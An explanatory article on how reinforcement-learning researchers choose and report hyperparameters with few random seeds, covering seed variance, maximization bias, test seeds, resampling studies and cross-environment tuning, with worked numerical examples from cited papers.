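# Choosing and reporting hyperparameters when learning algorithms are compared on few random seeds

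## Seeds, settings and scores in a reinforcement-learning experiment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, which runs from a start state to an end. Many algorithms reduce later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for each step of delay. A training run starts with an untrained agent and lasts a fixed number of steps, during which the algorithm changes the agent's rule for choosing actions to increase the return.

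Researchers who propose a new algorithm usually compare it with older ones. They choose settings for each algorithm, train each a few times and report their average scores. An average of a few runs may be far from the true mean, and the researchers may have searched longer for one algorithm's settings than for another's.

### Why two runs of the same program end far apart

A run draws many random numbers, and a generator produces them all from one starting number, the random seed. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the differences between runs to two sources. Each agent's neural network starts from random weights, and each agent then sees different data. The second source matters more than it would in ordinary machine learning, where the dataset is fixed. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting, so an agent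 that happens to find a reward early can learn from it, while another run of the same algorithm may go thousands of steps without finding one.

Runs with identical settings can score very differently. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained an agent 250 times with the same settings on Cartpole, a small simulated problem. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on it, and earns one point for every step the pole stays up. They used DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm in which a neural network predicts the return of each available action. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and its score was the average return over all its episodes. About 70% of the runs scored near 20, no better than pushing at random, and the other 30% scored near 250.

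Treat the two clusters as exactly 20 and 250, and the true mean is 89, a score that no single run gets. A researcher with three seeds will see one of four averages:

| Good runs among the three | Probability | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 20 |
| 1 | 44% | 97 |
| 2 | 19% | 173 |
| 3 | 3% | 250 |

If two researchers each train this same program on three seeds, their average scores will differ about 65% of the time, and the gap will then be at least 77 points. A reader who saw the two averages in a table under different algorithm names would conclude that one algorithm was clearly better.

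The number of seeds needed depends on the spread between runs and the size of the difference one hopes to detect. The standard formula gives n = 2(a + b)²σ²/Δ² runs for each algorithm, where Δ is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation from seed to seed, and a and b reflect the accepted rates of false alarms and misses (1.96 and 0.84 for the common choice of 5% and 20%). Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on the reinforcement-learning stage of language-model training, gives the requirement as about a hundred seeds for a gain of 2 percentage points and 16 for a gain of 5, based on the run-to-run spread measured there. The σ must be the spread across independent runs. The spread across test questions within one run is a different quantity, and using it in the formula gives a meaningless answer.

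Experiments usually use far fewer than a hundred runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), a review, gives 5 to 20 as the standard. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 30 for each combination of method and environment. Three is still fairly common. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on three seeds under one of its two training objectives. In the 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues judge five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and warn that even thirty can be too few when the distribution is badly skewed.

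### Settings, and what it costs to search them

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter fixes before training. Examples include the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights, and the entropy coefficient, which sets the weight of a bonus for keeping the agent's choice of actions random. The discount factor is usually a hyperparameter too. A configuration assigns a value to every hyperparameter. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 hyperparameters in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, a later algorithm of the same family, excluding those that describe the network's architecture.

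Grid search tries every combination of a short list of values for each hyperparameter, so the number of configurations is the product of the lengths of the lists (*Hyperparameter Optimization of Constraint Programming Solvers*, 2026). In the 2024 benchmark paper, Patterson and colleagues gave DQN eight learning rates, two sizes for its store of past experience and three refresh rates for a helper network, for a total of 48 configurations. Seven hyperparameters with three values each make 3⁷ = 2,187 configurations, which require 10,935 runs with five seeds and 65,610 with thirty. A run on the small control problems in the benchmark paper took twenty minutes. At that rate, running all 2,187 configurations with a single seed uses a month of processor time.

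A few groups do run experiments on this scale. Adkins and colleagues tested 625 configurations of PPO (proximal policy optimization, another standard algorithm) and several variants, with 200 runs of each, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs. Most experimenters cannot run that many, and many published results rely on a mix of default values and manual tuning, in which someone looks at the last result and uses judgement to change a setting. People who tune manually seldom record how many trials they ran.

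With a fixed budget, testing more configurations leaves fewer seeds for each. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured how much scores varied across configurations and across seeds in 731 pairings of an algorithm with a dataset. Scores varied more across configurations in 92% of the pairings, or 83% after outlying configurations were removed. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So extra seeds do not make up for a search that missed the good settings, but they matter a great deal once the search has narrowed to a few configurations with similar scores. These agents learned from fixed datasets, which removes the second of the two sources of randomness described above, and seeds may well matter more when agents gather their own data.

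A hyperparameter search needs one set of seeds for selecting a configuration (tuning seeds) and a separate set for measuring its performance afterwards (test seeds). Keeping them separate guards against maximization bias, the overstatement that comes from reporting the highest of several noisy averages as that configuration's true performance. *Learning Sparse Representations Incrementally in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) follows this practice. For each method, it ran a grid search with 30 runs per configuration and selected the configuration whose 95% confidence interval had the highest lower bound. It then evaluated each selected configuration with 500 new runs.

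### From first trial to published table

The usual path has about seven steps, and the experimenter makes a choice at each.

1. Pick the environments and the baselines, meaning the older algorithms that the new one has to beat. The experimenter also decides how long a run lasts and when to cut off an episode that has not ended by itself.
2. Get the new algorithm to learn at all. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop: adjust the algorithm or a setting, run it, record the score, and repeat until scores level off or the designer is happy. When to stop is a matter of taste.
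3. Decide which hyperparameters to search, over which values and with how many tuning seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), advise at least five. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, the range was probably too narrow.
4. Set the baselines. Copying the defaults from someone's code is cheap and can be badly unfair. In the 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on a simulated moon landing with defaults tuned for another task, and it failed. A little retuning made it very good.
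5. Select one configuration per algorithm, which takes a rule. For DQN on Cartpole, the learning rate with the best average was 2⁻⁹. The best single outcomes came at 2⁻¹⁰, and 2⁻⁷ was the safest against collapse.
6. Produce the runs to report. The experimenter either reuses the tuning runs or trains again on test seeds, and decides what to do with runs that crashed.
7. Summarize. The mean and the median can tell different stories, as can the end of training and the whole of it. Error bars are a choice too: with three runs, a 95% interval for the mean reaches 4.3 standard errors to either side, so a bar of one standard error looks far more precise than the data are.

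Hardly any of this is visible in the finished table. The same guide retraces a well-known comparison between soft actor-critic (SAC) and an older algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated running robot. The original paper used five runs. With thirty, SAC's average was lower than published and its spread was wider. The average recovered once the agents took random actions for their first 10,000 steps, a phase that appears in several examples in the released code but not in the paper. The narrow published spread came back only when Patterson and colleagues kept the best five seeds of thirty, which they call bad practice and did only to reproduce the result. This doesn't prove that the original authors picked seeds, since five runs can have a narrow spread by luck. SAC's lead also depended on the settings. With tuned settings for DDPG and no random phase for either algorithm, DDPG did as well as SAC and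 probably better.

### What the comparison is for

Whether a selection rule is sensible depends on the question. The 2023 guide separates three aims that papers often run together.

One aim of a comparison is to find the best an algorithm can do. For this, the experimenter tunes the algorithm on each environment separately, picks the configuration with the highest average score over the tuning seeds, and measures it on test seeds. This makes sense for a new idea whose extra settings someone might later learn to adjust automatically. The algorithms also need equal tuning effort. If one has a single hyperparameter with six values, a competing algorithm with two hyperparameters should get a grid of three by two, because a longer search raises the best observed score even when the algorithm is no better.

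A second aim is to learn how much an algorithm depends on its settings. The result is then the whole pattern of scores rather than a winning configuration. Adkins and colleagues reduce this pattern to one number. They rescale scores so that environments are comparable, average the best score in each environment, and subtract the average score of the best single configuration used in every environment. Suppose configuration A scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two environments, and B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning per environment gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The better fixed choice is B, which averages 0.65. The sensitivity is therefore 0.20, the part of the 0.85 that came from tuning per environment. When they applied this measure to PPO, the variants that raised its tuned score also raised its sensitivity, which suggests that some reported improvements arise partly because the variants gain more from per-environment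 tuning.

The remaining aim is to predict how well an algorithm would perform when deployed where tuning is impossible, such as in controlling a water-treatment plant. For this aim, experimenters must choose hyperparameters without using the results they want to predict. They can use published defaults, tune on other environments, or tune only on the beginning of the agent's life. Mesbahi and colleagues tuned DQN on only the first 100,000 steps of a 10-million-step life, and it did poorly over the full run. In one of their tasks, this short tuning phase selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole life selected 0.0001. Fast learning helps the agent early but hurts its performance later. Each value suits the period it was tuned on, so a score obtained under one tuning rule is poor evidence of the score under the other.

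### Self-play and cross-play

With more than one learner, the experimenter also has to decide who plays with whom. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Two agents that train together soon settle on a lever, and any lever will do. Suppose run A settles on lever 2, while runs B and C both happen to settle on lever 7. Taking the first player from one run and the second from another gives a matrix of pairings:

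| First player from | Second from A | Second from B | Second from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, for agents paired with the partners they trained with, and every entry is 1. The other cells hold the cross-play scores, for agents paired with partners from independent runs. Their mean is 0.33, but over many runs it would settle near 0.1, the chance that two runs choose the same lever. Three runs give only three distinct cross-play pairings, so the cross-play average is noisy here, while the self-play average has no noise.

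If the reward for one lever is changed from 1 to 0.9, it becomes the only lever that agents that have not trained together can single out. Agents that always pull it score 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way. Selection by self-play score would still favour agents that pull a lever with a reward of 1.

The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be just as wide in a real game. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must communicate through a limited supply of hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with an existing method called SAD, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and played 10,000 games for each cell of the 12 × 12 matrix. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Many of the off-diagonal pairs differed in network design as well as seed,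 so seed does not explain the whole drop. A previously published self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, although Hu and colleagues had picked that agent for its cross-play score.

"Independent" partners can also mean different things. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) separates cross-play with agents from the same algorithm from cross-play with agents from unrelated algorithms. In its Hanabi tests, an agent trained by off-belief learning scored 24.2 in self-play, 23.9 with others of its kind and 13.5 with the mixed pool. An agent trained by other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues, scored slightly lower on the first two, at 23.9 and 23.0, but higher on the third, at 16.4. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on which pairings the experimenter averages.

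In Hanabi and the lever game, both players receive the same reward, so each cell of the matrix holds one number. When players' interests differ, each cell holds one payoff per player. The experimenter then needs a welfare function, which turns those payoffs into a single number, to decide which configuration is best.

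## What theory says about picking the best of several noisy averages

Maximization bias appears even when every average in a search is unbiased. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse.

### Why the highest average is too high

Suppose we compare K configurations. Configuration k has a true mean μₖ, the average it would reach over an unlimited number of seeds, and an observed average Xₖ over n seeds. Each Xₖ is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment would approach μₖ. Let b be the configuration with the highest true mean.

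In any one experiment, the highest observed average is at least as high as b's, because b is one of the candidates. Averaging over many repetitions therefore gives

E[max Xₖ] ≥ E[X_b] = μ_b = max μₖ.

The highest average tends to overestimate the highest true mean, because a configuration is more likely to be picked when it draws good seeds than when it draws bad ones. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that this bias is zero only if the truly best configuration has the highest average every time. It also cites an older result that, with normal noise, no formula for the highest true mean is unbiased for every possible set of means, so any correction has to assume something about how the configurations differ.

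### How large the bias is

The size is easy to work out when all K configurations are equally good and the noise is normal. Let s be the standard deviation of scores from seed to seed. An average over n seeds has a standard error of s/√n, and the highest of K such averages exceeds the shared true mean by

(s/√n) × c,

where c is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest draws, and by symmetry c is half of it: 2.326/2 = 1.163 for five draws and 4.498/2 = 2.249 for fifty. With s = 10, the overstatement in points is:

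| Configurations tried | c | With 3 seeds each | With 30 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.163 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.249 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 14.5 | 4.6 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations. Going from 5 to 50 configurations roughly doubles it, while using ten times as many seeds divides it by 3.2. Keeping the bias at 6.7 points with 50 configurations takes about 11 seeds for each, or 550 runs instead of 15. For the grid of 2,187 configurations mentioned earlier, c is just under 3.5, so the bias with three seeds is about 20 points.

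A simulation by van Hasselt agrees with the formula. It compared 1,000 web advertisements, each with 100 visitors and a true click rate of 50%. The standard error is 5 percentage points and c is 3.24, so the advertisement with the highest observed click rate should look about 16 points better than it is. In the simulation, the overestimate was more than 15 points.

Reinforcement-learning scores are often far from normal, but the normal formula can still be accurate. Suppose someone ran several configurations on three seeds each, and all of them behaved like DQN in the Cartpole experiment described earlier, with scores near either 20 or 250 and a true mean of 89. The expected highest average would be about 160 with five configurations and about 230 with fifty. The formula gives 160 and 226. Noise with rare, very high scores can inflate the highest average by more than the formula predicts.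 A general upper bound that van Hasselt quotes allows an overestimate of up to √(K − 1) standard errors when all averages are equally noisy, which is 7 standard errors for fifty configurations.

### How unequal budgets produce a winner

Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and the experimenter tries 5 configurations of the first and 50 of the second. With three seeds and s = 10, the second will lead by 6.3 points on average. With thirty seeds the expected lead shrinks to 2.0 points, but the second algorithm comes out ahead just as often. If all 55 averages are independent and follow the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the second algorithm leads with probability 50/55, or 91%.

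An untuned baseline makes the problem worse. If the baseline runs only with its default settings, and these are just as good as anything in the other algorithm's grid of fifty, the expected gap is the full 13.0 points. If s is also known and the experimenter applies the usual test at the 5% level, the tuned algorithm will look significantly better about 31% of the time. The test is supposed to limit errors in that direction to 2.5%. Extra seeds do not lower the 31% rate either.

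Tuning budgets often do favor the new algorithm. Patterson and colleagues describe a "designer's curse", in which people who propose an algorithm have spent months tuning it and dropping the environments where it did badly, while the baselines have seldom had the same attention. Patterson and colleagues would rather risk giving the baselines a small advantage. Trying the same number of configurations for each algorithm gives them equal boosts from selection only if they are also equally noisy. With ten configurations and three seeds each, selection adds 8.9 points to an algorithm with s = 10 and 17.8 points to one with s = 20, so the noisier algorithm can win a seemingly fair search simply because it is noisier.

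### When the configurations truly differ

The overstatement is largest when all the configurations are equally good. If one is far better than the rest, it nearly always wins, so luck has little effect on which one is picked.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked this out for executives who choose the project with the highest estimated value. They simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. The article's figures came from a faulty simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. The gap and the overstatement are both in standard errors of the estimates:

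| Gap between neighbouring options | Overstatement of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article printed 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct value. In the running example with s = 10, a gap of 5.8 points is one standard error with three seeds and more than three standard errors with thirty. When the gap is more than three standard errors, the overstatement and the wrong choices almost vanish.

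Smith and Winkler's remedy, which the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes at length, is to combine each estimate with a prior, a description of how the true values are likely to be spread before anyone looks at the results. Suppose the true means of the configurations follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The observed averages then vary partly because the configurations differ and partly because of seeds. The share of the variance due to real differences is

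h = τ² / (τ² + s²/n).

The best guess for the true mean of a configuration with observed average X is m + h(X − m). With h = 0.5, a configuration that scored 20 points above the grid average is probably only 10 points better than that average. When every configuration has the same noise and the same number of seeds, this shrinkage pulls every average towards m by the same proportion, so it lowers the winner's score but doesn't change which configuration wins.

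Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, restate the result for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small test set. When their formula is applied to a hyperparameter search, the winner leads the average configuration by √(τ² + s²/n) × c, and a fraction h of that lead is real. With fifty configurations, s = 10, τ = 5.8 and three seeds, h is 0.5 and the winner leads by 18.4 points, of which 9.2 are real. With thirty seeds, h rises to 0.91 and the observed lead falls to 13.6 points, of which 12.4 are real. The larger experiment therefore finds a better configuration even though it reports a smaller lead.

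Hu and Tang tested the formula by also scoring the candidates on questions held back from the selection. With 16 selection questions, the winner's real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and the task. Across all set sizes tested, the fraction predicted by the normal version of the formula differed from the observed fraction by 0.064 on average. The prediction was too high where a few candidates were catastrophically bad. Grids in reinforcement learning often contain some settings that collapse, so the same error seems likely there. The failures would inflate τ and bring h too close to 1, so the correction to the winner's score would be too small.

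The harder problem is that nobody knows τ in advance, and five configurations with three seeds each give a very poor estimate of it. A badly chosen prior can also leave the bias as large as before. Van Hasselt gives an example with two fair coins, each tossed twice. Taking the higher share of heads overstates the true 0.5 by 0.156 on average. A Bayesian estimate that treats every probability of heads as equally likely for each coin overstates it by 0.158, because that prior implies that the better of two coins probably favors heads.

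### What new seeds repair and what they leave

The two-stage procedure, which selects a configuration on tuning seeds and reports only its runs on test seeds, requires no prior. The test runs played no part in the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate for the chosen configuration. Their error bars are also more reliable. If an experimenter tries fifty equally good configurations on thirty seeds each and reports the winner's tuning runs, the score is 4.1 points too high on average, but a 95% interval extends only about 3.7 points to either side and misses the true mean more than half the time.

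Re-evaluating the chosen configuration on new seeds does not correct a wrong choice. Take two configurations with true means of 100 and 92, again with s = 10 and three tuning seeds each. The better one gets the higher tuning score 84% of the time. Over many repetitions, the winning tuning score averages 100.7, while the true mean of the chosen configuration averages 98.7. On average, the winning score overstates the true mean of the chosen configuration by 2.0 points and that of the better configuration by 0.7. The difference of 1.3 points is the regret, the average performance lost through wrong choices. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the overstatement of the chosen option always equals the overstatement of the best option plus the regret.

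Scoring the chosen configuration on separate test seeds lowers the reported score to 98.7 on average. That is an accurate estimate of how good the chosen configuration is, but it is 1.3 points below the best the algorithm can do, a larger error than the 0.7 points without test seeds. Van Hasselt proved that choosing on one sample and scoring on another never overstates the best true mean on average, and understates it whenever a wrong choice is possible. Understating is usually safer for a researcher with a new algorithm, though the baseline's score will also be too low if its search picked a poor configuration.

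In simulated experiments with two options, Berman and colleagues found that choosing the option with the higher average gave the lowest regret. Corrections helped only in estimating the chosen option's score. When the options were similar, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate. This method chooses on one part of the data and scores on another, then swaps the parts and averages the results. When the options were far apart, the uncorrected score did best.

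Patterson and colleagues recommend the two-stage procedure as a reasonable start but warn that its intervals are overconfident. In the example with true means of 100 and 92, a hundred test runs give an interval of about ±2 points. The interval lies around 100 in 84% of studies and around 92 in the other 16%, where it excludes 100, and a reader of a single study cannot tell which of these intervals it reports.

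Test seeds also don't make unequal budgets fair once configurations differ. With τ = 5.8 and three tuning seeds, the winner of a fifty-configuration search leads the average configuration by 18.4 points, and the winner of a five-configuration search leads by 9.5. Scoring on new seeds halves both leads, which still leaves a gap of about 4.4 points between two algorithms that are equally good across their grids. The gap is real, but it exists because the larger search found a better configuration, not because its algorithm is better.

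The test also needs enough seeds of its own. With three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.303, which is large because three scores give only a rough estimate of their spread. If their standard deviation is 10, the interval extends 24.8 points to either side, so an average of 100 is compatible with a true mean from 75 to 125. With ten runs, the multiplier falls to 2.262 and the interval to 7.2 points on either side. When two algorithms have three runs each and the same standard deviation of 10, their averages must differ by about 23 points to be significant at the 5% level. Many published differences on three seeds would fail that test even if no hyperparameters had been tuned.

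### The objection about discarded runs

In a search over 48 configurations with 10 tuning seeds each, followed by 100 test runs, 480 of the 580 runs never appear in the result. Patterson and colleagues credit the complaint that this is wasteful to Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Jordan and colleagues are more concerned that, without the missing runs, the tuned score shows what an algorithm can achieve but not what it is likely to achieve. They imagine an algorithm whose hyperparameters include every weight of its network. Tuning would then do all the learning, and the algorithm would look optimal.

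Repeating the entire search is one way to include the uncertainty of the choice. Jordan and colleagues consider a procedure of this kind by Dabney but reject it because it requires too much computation. Repeating N tuning trials T times takes N × T runs and produces only T independent scores. With 48 configurations and 30 repetitions, that is 1,440 runs for 30 scores.

Their own method replaces tuning with settings drawn at random from fixed ranges for each run, so every run counts towards the result. They tested eleven algorithms on 15 simple environments, with 10,000 runs of each algorithm on each environment. All eleven were close to optimal with good settings, but under random settings two variants of older algorithms that adjust their own learning rates did clearly better than the rest. PPO ranked last, though its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of eight others.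 Unlike a tuned comparison, the method measures how well an algorithm does when nobody tunes it. The result also depends on the ranges, which the experimenter still has to choose.

Patterson and colleagues suggest a way to repeat the search with less computation. They collect, say, ten runs per configuration, draw ten with replacement from each configuration's runs, and note the highest resampled average across configurations. After many repetitions, they report the mean and spread of these maxima. The spread usefully reflects the uncertainty of the choice, but the mean does not remove the overstatement. Each resampled average centres on the observed one, so by the inequality derived above, the mean of the maxima is at least as high as the original winning score. One way to avoid this would be to score each resampled winner on the runs left out of that draw.

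### Why manual tuning is the hard case

Van Hasselt points out that reporting the best result after manual tuning also means reporting the highest of K averages, so the same bias applies. The formulas depend on K, however, which is usually unknown after manual tuning. With three seeds, an experimenter who tried fifty settings but remembers trying about five would deduct 6.7 points, when the overstatement could be 13.0.

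A complete log would still not be enough, because the trials are not independent. The experimenter tries something similar after a good result and something different after a bad one, and stops when the score looks good enough. Luck in one trial therefore affects which trials come next and how many there are.

This can push the error in either direction. Suppose a change to the settings lowers performance by 8.2 points, which is one standard error for a difference between two three-seed averages when s = 10. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that in such cases the measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so a harmful change that the experimenter keeps will appear to have gained about 4 points. But when the current setting owes its score to luck, later changes are also less likely to be accepted. In Hu and Tang's loops, which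 tested every version on the same 16 questions, replacements for an already selected version overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by the formula for fresh questions. The error still built up, and after 11 to 20 rounds the selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13.6 points more than at the start. Hu and Tang conclude that their formulas no longer describe the process once a loop reuses its test set. Someone who adjusts settings by hand on the same three seeds has much the same problem and usually keeps no log.

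When a person tunes by hand, test seeds still give an unbiased score for the chosen setting, provided that the search is over. An experimenter who sees a disappointing test result and goes back to adjust the learning rate has turned the test seeds into tuning seeds. Even with fresh seeds, the experimenter cannot measure how much the choice would vary if the tuning were repeated, because they would remember what worked the first time. Anyone can rerun a written search procedure and see how often it picks a different configuration.

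## Resampling studies: how often few seeds give the wrong ranking

A resampling study estimates how often a hyperparameter search on few seeds leads to a wrong conclusion, without repeating the whole search thousands of times, which would take more compute than almost anyone has. Researchers train every configuration hundreds of times, store the scores, and treat the averages over all stored runs as the truth. To imitate an ordinary paper, they draw a few stored runs of each configuration at random, pick the best configuration for each algorithm, and rank the algorithms. They then compare this ranking with the true one. Drawing from stored scores takes almost no compute, so they can imitate thousands of papers.

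### Testing an algorithm against itself

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran DDPG 42 times with the same settings on a simulated running robot, then repeatedly drew two groups of runs from the 42 and tested whether the groups differed. Because all the runs used the same program and settings, every significant difference was a false alarm. A test at the 5% level should give 5% false alarms. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, gave slightly more than 5%. A bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing from the observed runs with replacement, gave about 10%. In a separate demonstration, one group of five DDPG runs scored significantly better than another group of five with the same settings (p = 0.031).

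Most of the tutorial is about power analysis, the seed-number calculation introduced earlier. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference is as large as the observed one, a test misses it 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. They then ran ten seeds of each and found a clear difference.

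The pilot study is the weak point of power analysis, because a handful of runs often gives too small a standard deviation. In one of their examples, the correct standard deviation leads to a sample size of 17 seeds, but a five-run pilot can easily underestimate it by 40%, and the experimenter would then use only 7. They therefore advise running at least 20 pilot runs and then using more seeds than the calculation gives. Power analysis also treats both configurations as fixed, so it doesn't account for the errors that come from choosing them.

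### Ten thousand simulated papers

In the 2024 benchmark paper, Patterson and colleagues included the choice of configuration in the simulation. They compared four algorithms. DQN and DeepQ both use neural networks and differ only in how strongly large prediction errors affect learning. Q-learning and Expected Sarsa (ESARSA) are older methods, used here with tile coding, a fixed way of dividing the possible situations into overlapping tiles. The six small environments were Cartpole, the moon landing, a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), a weak car that must climb a hill (Mountain Car), and two flat worlds, one with a cliff to avoid and one with puddles.

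The grid had 48 configurations for each network algorithm and 72 for each tile-coding algorithm. With 250 runs of every configuration in every environment, that makes 360,000 runs. Patterson and colleagues then simulated 10,000 papers for each sample size and counted how often a paper put the four algorithms in the wrong order:

| Runs per configuration | Acrobot | Cartpole | CliffWorld | Moon landing | Mountain Car | PuddleWorld |
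|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 7% | 54% | 16% | 22% | 18% |
| 10 | 31% | 0% | 19% | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| 30 | 22% | 0% | 14% | 1% | 7% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Four algorithms can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random guess would be wrong 96% of the time. Three runs do much better, but in Acrobot and CliffWorld they give the right order only about half the time. The chance of getting at least one order wrong also grows with the number of environments. If the draws in different environments are independent, the probability that a paper gets the order right in all six is 12% with three runs, 40% with ten, 57% with thirty and 99% with a hundred.

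The table counts every wrong order equally, whether it swaps two algorithms with nearly the same average or puts the worst one first. A 54% error rate in CliffWorld therefore doesn't mean that 54% of papers would recommend a bad algorithm.

The true ranking in this design also holds only for this grid, a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of at most 500 steps (50 in CliffWorld). A finer grid might put another algorithm first. Because the design needs hundreds of runs of every configuration, Patterson and colleagues had to pick environments that need little compute. On a large task, both the spread between runs and the gaps between algorithms may be different, so readers can't assume the percentages apply there. The simulated papers also followed a stricter procedure than many real ones, since they searched a fixed grid mechanically and never tuned by hand.

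The same kind of experiment can also check whether the winning score is accurate. In the 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues report on 1,000 experiments that each tuned DQN on Mountain Car. About 96% overstated the average performance of the best configuration in the grid, as expected from maximization bias.

### Rare failures and trimmed means

In PuddleWorld, going from three runs to ten hardly lowers the error rate. Rare failures are a likely reason. The guide describes a DQN configuration that does very badly there in about 5% of its runs. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no such failure. The average is then too high and the spread too small, and in one such sample several common types of 95% interval missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate average.

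The sample Bernstein interval, which is more cautious, did include the true mean. But it was so wide that Patterson and colleagues needed up to 1,000 runs to tell DQN from another algorithm, compared with 30 runs using the bootstrap.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a different summary for small samples, the interquartile mean. As Patterson and colleagues describe it, this mean drops the highest and lowest 25% of scores and averages the rest. A few extreme runs then have little effect, and the result varies less from sample to sample.

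Patterson and colleagues object that the extreme runs may be the most important. In the moon-landing task, some DQN agents flew off and never came back, and in the cliff world a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. Suppose an algorithm scores 250 in 80% of its runs and 20 in the rest. Its mean is 204, but its interquartile mean is 250, the same as for an algorithm that never fails. The interquartile mean can hide any failure rate up to 25% in this way.

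The objection is weaker when the scores come from many environments. A large collection of Atari games includes some that are nearly trivial and others that are nearly impossible, and both can distort an average. Patterson and colleagues asked the authors and report that use across many environments was what they intended.

### One configuration for all environments

*Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers stop tuning separately for each environment. This published version changed "Setting" in the benchmark's name to "Tuning". The procedure has four steps.

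1. Run every configuration in every environment with a few tuning seeds, such as three.
2. Put the scores on a common scale. For each environment, pool the scores of all algorithms and configurations, and replace each score by the share of the pool that lies below it. A return of −200 in PuddleWorld becomes 0.8 if it beats 80% of the runs there.
3. Average these shares across environments, and choose the one configuration with the highest average for each algorithm.
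4. Run that configuration many more times in every environment, for example 100 times, and report those runs.

With six environments, three seeds give 18 scores for each configuration, so the choice in step 3 depends less on luck than one based on three scores. Patterson and colleagues simulated this procedure 10,000 times, with three tuning seeds and 250 evaluation runs. Every simulation gave the true overall order, with ESARSA first, then Q-learning, DeepQ and DQN. They estimated that the procedure would take 1,762 hours of processor time, less than the 2,208 hours for per-environment tuning with ten seeds.

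That comparison is inexact. The 2,208 hours cover only ten runs of every configuration, so those papers had no separate evaluation, while the benchmark uses about 1,100 of its 1,762 hours for evaluation runs. Its reliability may come partly from these runs and partly from averaging over environments, and the experiment does not separate the two. The benchmark's task is also easier because it produces one overall order, and its orders within single environments were less consistent.

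Tuning a single configuration for all environments can reveal problems that separate tuning hides. DeepQ looked reliable everywhere when it had a configuration for each environment. With a single configuration, it did worse than random actions in the cliff world and the moon landing, because the configuration that worked best overall worked badly in those two environments. The four algorithms ranked the same overall in both cases, so a reader who looked only at ranks would have missed the failure.

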